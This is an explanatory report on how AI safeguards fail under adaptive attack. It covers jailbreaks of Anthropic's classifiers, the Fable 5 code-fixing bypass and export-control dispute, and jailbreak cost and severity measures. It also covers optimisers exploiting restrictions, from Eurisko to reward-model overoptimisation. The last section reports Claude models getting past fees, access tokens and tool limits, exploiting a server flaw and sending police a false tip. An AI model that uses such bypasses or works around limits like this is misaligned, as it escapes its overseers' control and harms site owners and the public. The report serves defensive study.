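### The missing adaptive tests

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defences out of their study because, in most of the chosen tasks, the agent's plan did not depend on text the attacker controlled, so the attacks were certain to fail. They recommended testing these defences on tasks where the plan does depend on outside text, and noted that the defences suit a limited range of tasks. Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL, so their test of it would not have been fully independent.

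Narisetty and colleagues compared several defences of this kind and found that most of the evidence for them came from static benchmarks. Some developers had attacked their own systems, but no independent group had run a standard adaptive test across the whole class. Static benchmarks had once made Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign look safe too. Code that enforces fixed rules should be harder to get round than a detector, but it still needs to be tested against adaptive attacks.

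Narisetty and colleagues also ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks every action against a list of permissions. A language model writes and updates the list, so they aimed their attack at that model. With a small agent, Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack reached only 2.6%. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%.

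The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The adaptive attack may have done worse than the standard one because it was a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the attack's instructions made the agent less likely to follow them. They tried only one design, on one small model, and they work for a company that builds this type of security tool.

A more demanding test would restrict the attacker to actions that the rules already allow. KataGo's rule against early passing completely blocked the first attack on KataGo, but the next adversary won by exploiting a different weakness. An attacker facing CaMeL or Progent would probably also look for something the rules don't block, such as changing the amount on an invoice that the agent has permission to pay.

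## Safety classifiers on Claude and other frontier models

Anthropic protects Claude with safety classifiers, separate AI models that block requests and answers they classify as harmful. They do the same job as the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, but Anthropic has tested its classifiers for much longer and has stated which attackers it wants them to stop.

The first version was mainly meant to stop attackers with limited skill. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents it as a safeguard for future models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. Making a weapon involves many steps, so a jailbreak that gets only one question answered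 is far less useful.

### Training from written rules

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden. Anthropic adds translations and versions written in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains the classifiers on all of it. In the original system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked Claude's answer.

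When attackers find a new method, Anthropic can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain. But the classifiers, like StruQ and Circuit Breakers, still learn from examples prepared in advance, so Anthropic also paid people to attack the classifiers.

In the first trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. The prototype, however, refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to be practical.

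A cheaper version reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of users' requests and raised computing costs by 23.7%. The 4.4% figure comes from a static test, so a public challenge in February 2025 is better evidence of how the system would fare against adaptive attackers. About 339 people with some success at jailbreaking spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had obtained detailed answers to all eight of the challenge's questions. One had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

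Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found. But a real attacker would have more than a week.

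### Checking requests and answers together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers hid a request by scattering it through harmless-looking material. Others had Claude disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. These attacks also made Claude less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with another. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that damage the answers less.

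Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This cost 50% more to run than the separate classifiers, so the researchers added a cheaper first check. If the first check costs c₁ per exchange and passes a share f of exchanges to a second check costing c₂, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂.

In the first two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent it about 10% of exchanges. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the whole system averaged 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The latest system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude's network has already computed while writing the answer. The probe uses almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly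 an eighth of the earlier figure.

The probe averages its score over a stretch of text so that one suspicious word doesn't get an answer blocked. The probe and the second classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the system combines their scores before deciding whether to block an exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each design. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

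| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

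Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the latest design adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The new design refuses about 500 requests per million, down from about 3,800.

The evidence that the latest design is also the hardest to break is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the prizes and questions changed between some of the tests.

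The time needed to find a jailbreak is another measure of robustness. Four people found universal jailbreaks for the separate classifiers and reported spending an average of 27 hours. The only universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody found one for the latest design, and its single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. But these figures include only the people who succeeded. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total attacking the latest design, so a newcomer should expect to need far more than 30 hours to find such a vulnerability.

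Paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the two classifiers run in sequence either. Experts outside the programme found one, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's participants were evidently not the strongest attackers Anthropic could face.

### Looking for patterns across many requests

In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had used about $330 and 660,000 queries to find a universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers.

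That is one twentieth of a cent per query, so the price does little to deter an attacker. The number of queries gives developers a much easier way to catch attackers. UK AISI thinks that improving a classifier that judges one exchange at a time may not be enough, and recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. An account that sends thousands of blocked requests is suspicious even if each request on its own looks like an honest mistake, and the developer can ban the account.

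Suppose half of the 660,000 queries set off the classifier and the developer bans an account after 100 blocked requests (both numbers are invented). The attacker would then need 3,300 accounts. If each cost $5 to set up, they would cost $16,500 in total, 50 times as much as the queries. An ordinary user with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would reach 100 blocked requests only after about 200,000 requests. A security engineer or biologist whose work sets off the classifier 5% of the time would reach 100 after about 2,000, so the developer needs to investigate accounts before banning them.

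A determined organisation could still obtain 3,300 accounts. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, companies that copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers often use thousands of fake accounts. A developer therefore has to count blocked requests on each account and also recognise which accounts belong to the same attacker.

Watching traffic this way also affects customers' privacy, because the developer has to store conversations to search them. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the change had real downsides with customers. It later announced a system in which businesses store the data themselves, and promised eligible customers that it would not keep their data in the meantime.

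UK AISI's result is an imperfect guide to real attacks. Developing the attack took months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The accounts used were exempt from bans, whereas a developer would probably have banned ordinary ones. Anthropic had designed its classifiers for less skilled attackers with less time and smaller query budgets. UK AISI makes these points in its own account of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose classifier UK AISI had also attacked, have since added specific countermeasures.

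The $330 is therefore not what a criminal would have paid in February. But researchers have to develop an attack only once. If development costs D, each use costs r and people use the method m times, the average cost per use is

D/m + r.

If development cost $100,000, a single use would cost $100,330, while a hundred uses would cost $1,330 each. UK AISI withheld some details and released no code, which keeps the number of uses small for now. Others could still develop a similar method, and AI could make development much cheaper.

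### The export controls on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it expected more capable opponents than before. It wrote that the safeguards had to withstand "sustained and sophisticated attempts", partly because criminals could make money from the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic released the same model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

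When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model (originally Claude Opus 4.8) answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a prize programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although UK AISI made some progress towards one during a short test. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and found that Fable 5 still refused every harmful request about cyberattacks.

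Researchers at Amazon soon got past Fable 5's safeguards with an ordinary-sounding request to fix code. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who describes the method in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. It refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. Through several manual steps, the researchers then turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

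On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The government gave little public explanation. Anthropic said the order did not describe the security concern in detail. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the government reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, so could the country's adversaries. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, mentions White House concern about China in particular. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned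 After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release.

A foreign government can presumably repeat what Amazon's researchers did, but Anthropic's main objection was that it would gain almost nothing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the jailbreak narrow and warned that withdrawing models for such a finding would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

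Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models tested could produce the demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but dozens of outside security experts agreed with its general point in an open letter, writing that such models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. However, Moussouris said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report.

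Moussouris argued that there was no jailbreak. Defenders constantly need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and in her view Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse for them. Senator Mark Warner, who favours more regulation of AI, also criticised the decision and called for clear rules and consistent standards.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had correctly warned that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders, although her claim that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour was wrong. In July, she complained of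 "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while adversaries keep working.

The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it shows little about what would happen if an attacker changed the wording or the steps. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Their assessment is more reassuring than the 99% figure, though it also suggests that they did not share the alarm over the original version.

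### Why harmless requests set off the classifiers

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests a safety margin. If the classifier makes a small mistake, or a jailbreak weakens it slightly, the requests that get through should mostly come from this margin and do little damage.

A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm from answering a harmful request, and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better when

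pH > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + H).

If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 999 in 1,000 requests just above that threshold are harmless, and users who send them will think the classifier is broken. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model makes each false alarm do less harm, so the developer can set the threshold even lower.

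The difficult step is estimating p, because an opponent can influence it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The more often they do this, the more likely an ordinary-looking request is to be harmful, and the larger the margin has to be. As the margin grows, legitimate researchers lose access.

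Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by scope. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests that are in the margin or ambiguous, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of dangerous behaviours. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor. Under this classification, Amazon's technique worked but did no harm. That judgment depends on where Anthropic draws the line between ambiguous and harmful requests, which was part of its disagreement with the government.

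Anthropic has since reduced the margin. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology rules with help from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 now helps users with everyday medical questions, but not with virology or drug design. A classifier can reduce false alarms without letting more dangerous requests through if it becomes more precise, but not if it is only loosened. Anthropic says the new version is more precise, and its diagram also shows the classifier allowing requests that used to fall in the margin. The company checked that the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications.

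On the next model, Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity classifiers intervene about 60% less often per coding session, partly because Anthropic allows users to search for software flaws. Such searches were much of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. The classifiers still block requests to write code that exploits the flaws. Anthropic, two outside organisations and an automated test by the security company Gray Swan found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

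### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The Fable 5 dispute was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak, a question that had come up before. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak.

Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

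1. Capability gain: how much the jailbreak lets someone do that existing tools, including weaker AI models, do not.
2. Breadth: how many different harmful tasks it works for.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and how few attempts it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) describes scores from CJS-0, for an informative finding, to CJS-4, for a critical one. Anthropic promised to immediately begin countermeasures against the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It also announced a team to monitor reports around the clock.

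Alongside the scale, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. SecurityBrief UK describes its four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. A shared list makes it easier to agree on whether somebody has bypassed a safeguard or received an answer the developer meant to allow.

On this scale, Amazon's technique would score low for capability gain if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. It also needed several manual steps, which lowers its score for ease of weaponisation. Both scores can change even if the jailbreak doesn't. If someone automates the manual steps and publishes the tool, the technique immediately becomes easy to use and find. A score therefore describes the danger from current attackers, and developers need to review it as tools and knowledge spread.

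The scale also doesn't settle who applies it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* complains that developers grade reports about their own models by opaque standards, and that they often give outsiders no way to report a jailbreak or require them to sign overly broad secrecy agreements. Publishing the criteria answers only part of this complaint, because a company may still score its own failures too leniently.

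Developers have continued working on a common standard for rating jailbreaks. On 10 November 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. It rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

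*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the safeguards of four companies' models by the cost of breaking them. In July 2026, FAR.AI divided known jailbreaks into their basic elements, built a toolkit that automatically recombined those elements into many different attacks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI then calculated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal attack.

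| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all domains, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | none found, probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | none found, probably over $14,000 |

Breaking the most resistant models cost at least 240 times as much as breaking the least resistant. Since all four models faced the same attacks, the differences must come largely from their safeguards. Some successful attacks used elements that anyone could find on public forums in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI also notes that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against.

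An attacker who fails against Claude can try Grok instead, which is a form of displacement. This matters less if Grok cannot do what the attacker wants. Fable 5's classifiers therefore provide the most protection for abilities that no poorly protected model has, and this protection shrinks as other models gain those abilities.

FAR.AI's prices assume a low-effort attacker who runs the toolkit and learns little from the results. For some models, an expert who studied what worked and improved it found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also deliberately left some attacks out of the test. It therefore treats a good result as a minimum standard, since passing shows only that a model resisted the attacks in the toolkit. A model that fails is certainly vulnerable to cheap attacks.

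The $14,000 for Fable 5 and UK AISI's $330 for Constitutional Classifiers measure different things. UK AISI attacked earlier safeguards with a method it had spent months developing, and counted only the cost of running it. FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak with its particular toolkit. Somebody with a better method might spend much less, so developers who expect skilled attackers should not be reassured by the $14,000 figure. It does suggest that jailbreaking Fable 5 is beyond most of the people Anthropic built its first classifiers to stop.

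### Whether repairs keep up with attacks

Anthropic now relies heavily on repairing its safeguards quickly. It accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make finding one so slow and expensive that it can stop attackers before they use it on a large scale.

Suppose attackers need A days on average to find a new jailbreak, and the developer needs D days to notice and repair it. If this cycle keeps repeating, a working jailbreak exists for a share

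D/(A + D)

of the time. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. If repairs always took that long and attackers needed 60 days for each new jailbreak, one would be available 23% of the time. With repairs in a single day, the figure would be under 2%.

This calculation assumes that the developer notices every jailbreak, but a criminal would not report one as Amazon's researchers did. It also assumes that repairs do not make the next jailbreak easier to find. Repairs to KataGo stopped the known cyclic attacks but not slightly modified ones.

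How much a quick fix helps also depends on the kind of harm. When the developer fixes a jailbreak, a hacker who needs the model's help for weeks loses it, but someone who already has instructions for a biological weapon keeps them. This is a good reason to use a larger safety margin for biology than for cybersecurity.

In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten D by having an AI agent learn from each successful attack without retraining. After the agent finishes a task, a separate call to the same language model checks whether the agent did anything harmful. If it did, the system writes a general rule describing the warning signs and the correct response, and files it with related rules. Before the next task, the system adds the three most relevant rules, and any broader rules that cover them, to the agent's instructions.

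Le and colleagues tested this with two attacking programs that revise their prompts after seeing the defended agent's responses. The table compares the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Best of four fixed defences | Learning defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
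| GLM 5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The learning defence did best in every row. The improvement was very large for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the easiest model to attack, but for Kimi K3 the learning defence beat the best fixed defence by only two to three percentage points. Adaptive attackers still succeeded on 7% to 18% of requests.

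The defences, especially the fixed ones, again looked much stronger in static tests than against an adaptive attacker. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, attacks prepared in advance succeeded 8.2% of the time against Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, while AutoDAN-Turbo, which adapts, succeeded 97.9% of the time. Against the learning defence, the rates were 3.1% and 17.8%.

These results come from the defence's inventors, and the attackers had a fixed number of queries for each request. An attacker with more queries, or with a method designed for this defence, might do better. The system also learns only from attacks it detects. If the judge misses a disguised answer, the system adds no new rule, and the attacker can use the same disguise again. Anthropic had to replace its separate request and answer classifiers because of this kind of disguise.

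A defence that learns from its users also gives attackers a way to influence it. Le and colleagues cite work in which attackers planted false experiences in an agent's memory, which affected its behaviour in later sessions. An attacker might, for example, try to provoke rules so broad that the agent refuses legitimate work. The learning defence caused little such refusal in the tests, where the agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash completed as many of AgentDojo's harmless tasks as before. But the attackers in those tests were trying to get harmful answers, not to corrupt the rules.

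## Restrictions on a system that optimises

In the cases so far, the opponent has been outside the system that the measure protects. A restriction can also fail because the AI system it restricts, or the process that trains that system, adapts to it. An optimiser searches for whatever scores highest on some criterion. If somebody adds a rule and the search runs again, it finds the highest-scoring option that the rule allows. An optimiser can adapt without malice and without understanding the rule, as bacteria do when exposed to an antibiotic.

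### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a navigation program always picks the quickest way across a town. Elm Street takes 10 minutes, Oak Street 10.5, Ash Street 11 and the ring road 14. The residents of Elm Street complain about the traffic, so the town makes the program avoid their street, hoping that drivers will use the ring road. The program sends everyone down Oak Street instead. If the town bans Oak Street as well, the traffic moves to Ash Street. Drivers use the ring road only after the town bans Ash Street too.

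More generally, suppose a program chooses the action a with the highest score U(a), and its designers then forbid a set of actions B. The program now chooses

the action a outside B with the highest U(a).

The ban does not change U, so whatever made the forbidden action attractive still makes similar actions attractive. Alignment researchers call the program's new choice the nearest unblocked strategy. Replacing the ban with a penalty makes little difference. If the program treated Elm Street as five minutes slower than it is, the traffic would still move to Oak Street.

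The town can solve its problem by banning through traffic from all residential streets at once. Designers have more trouble when there are too many options to list and no exact definition of the bad ones. In noughts and crosses, a designer can check that no other square works like the centre. Chess has too many positions to check, but "winning" has an exact definition that a program can use. A program with the goal of making people happy has neither advantage. If it gives people heroin and its designers forbid that, it can switch to one of many other drugs with similar effects. It is hard to write a definition that covers all of these drugs but allows ordinary medicine.

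A restriction may also seem to work only because the system has few options. If a new residential street opens, the traffic may leave the ring road again. In the same way, an AI system that keeps within a restriction during testing may get round it after developers give it new tools or abilities.

The new strategy is likely to resemble the forbidden one, as the word "nearest" suggests, if similar actions have similar scores, like the parallel streets. Otherwise, the next-best option may look completely different.

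### Eurisko's naval fleets

An early example is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that it worked in eight domains, including number theory, chip design and naval fleets. The fleets were for a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players designed warships within a fixed budget. George Johnson, writing for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, says that Eurisko, "with some help from its inventor", easily won the tournament in 1981.

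One of Eurisko's rules of thumb was to look at extreme cases. According to Lenat, nearly all the ships in the winning fleet were identical, with maximum armour and almost no agility. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship so agile that nothing could hit it.

Another tactic used the rule that part of each fleet had to stay out of the battle to carry fuel. Eurisko gave this job to warships, which could then swap places with damaged ships from the front line. The rules explicitly allowed such exchanges, but players had used them only in desperation.

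The organisers changed the rules for 1982, making the exchange slower and banning the ship that nothing could hit. In Lenat's view, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. Under the new rules, a damaged ship could sink itself to avoid slowing the rest of the fleet. Lenat also credits much of the 1982 fleet's strength to a ship with massive weapons and no defences. According to Hobby Pages (2025), a hobbyist's website, the organisers asked Lenat not to take part in 1983.

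The self-sinking ship did much the same job as the exchange, since both got damaged ships out of the way. But the whole 1982 fleet was not a near copy of the old one. Hobby Pages describes it as almost the opposite, fast and unarmoured, though without having found the actual design. In Go, too, one patch to KataGo led to a completely different attack, while another led to slight variations on the old one. Designers should therefore expect a new exploit after a ban, but cannot count on it resembling the old one.

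Eurisko's win is weaker evidence about what a program can do by itself. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program about 40%. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, so other players could find the weakness in the rules too.

Eurisko's chip designs are a less famous example but may be closer to the problem of AI safety. Chip designers followed spacing rules that were stricter than necessary, to guarantee that a circuit would work. Lenat reports that almost all of Eurisko's designs broke many of these rules at once, and that these designs were, "not surprisingly", its best. A safety margin usually reduces performance, so a search for the best performance will tend to use up the margin unless something enforces it.

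### Training a model against a fixed judge

Training a language model can also exploit a fixed measure. Developers often want a model to give answers that people prefer, but asking people to judge every answer would cost too much. Instead, they collect a limited number of human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. This training can exploit any mistake in the reward model that produces high scores.

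Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage is done by optimising too hard against a reward model. To avoid the cost of human judges, they treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used the labelled pairs to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller reward models and recorded what happened to the true reward.

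One method they used was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. To measure how far this changes the answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives answer y with probability Q(y), and the optimised version gives it with probability P(y), the divergence is

KL = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. This gives 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000.

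Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. At first the reward rises almost in proportion to d, but the βd term gradually takes over. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, R peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. At that point, all the optimisation has achieved nothing. Beyond it, the answers are worse than those of the original model.

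Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n selection would take about 200 billion answers to each question, so a developer with this reward model would never get there this way. The problem can occur in practice with a worse reward model: with β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which takes only about 147 answers to each question.

The small reward model's score keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it also predicted results for n up to 60,000.

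Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality, so choosing a higher-scoring answer still helps. Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to answers that have become far too long.

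They also tested restricting the optimiser with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training earlier. At any given distance from the starting model, it raised the small reward model's score but did not measurably improve the true reward. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

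A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more. The gap between the two scores was about the same for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring, but Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and thought that more capable models might one day manipulate a reward model deliberately.

### Retraining the judge

Developers can slow the decline by collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers and training a new reward model on them. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues' formula is R = d(α − β log d). If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model for each, the formula becomes

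R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. With a single reward model, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. With four, it peaks at 5.4 when d is about 10.9, so the peak is four times as high and occurs at four times the value of d. This follows from the assumption that every stage repeats the first with the same α and β. Gao and colleagues did not test that assumption, and they expect it to fail if the stages become too short.

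Retraining makes the judge adapt along with the model, much as adversarial training does for an image classifier, but it cannot correct mistakes in the comparisons used for training. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. More comparisons from people fooled in this way would not help.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, and found that the same kind of formula fitted their results. They also tried correcting for a known exploit, the tendency to write longer answers, but the correction did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

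Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the average true reward cannot rise by more than

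σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a particular question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, and the model may start to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit only slowly. If we ignore p and the other constants, raising the limit by 41% requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 300,000 to 90 billion.

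Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The best true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The limit applies when developers choose the comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards. It does not rule out a larger gain from retraining, in which each set of comparisons depends on what the model has already learned.

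Exploiting the measure in training may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic linked such exploits to wider misbehaviour in an experimental model, including sabotage of safety tools.

### Workarounds on real websites

Restrictions can also fail after training, when a model looks for a way to complete a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models working around limits on real websites or in their own tools. Some reached data that required a fee or an access token. Others bypassed limits on the tool they used to read web pages, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

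A list of prohibitions can leave gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a web form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general.

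The cases in which models got round a fee or a tool's limits fit the argument better than Haiku's false tip, because a restriction blocked one way of completing the task and the model used another. Haiku was probably not looking for a substitute for something forbidden. Nothing suggests that it had first tried a prohibited action, and a false tip might reasonably count as destructive anyway.

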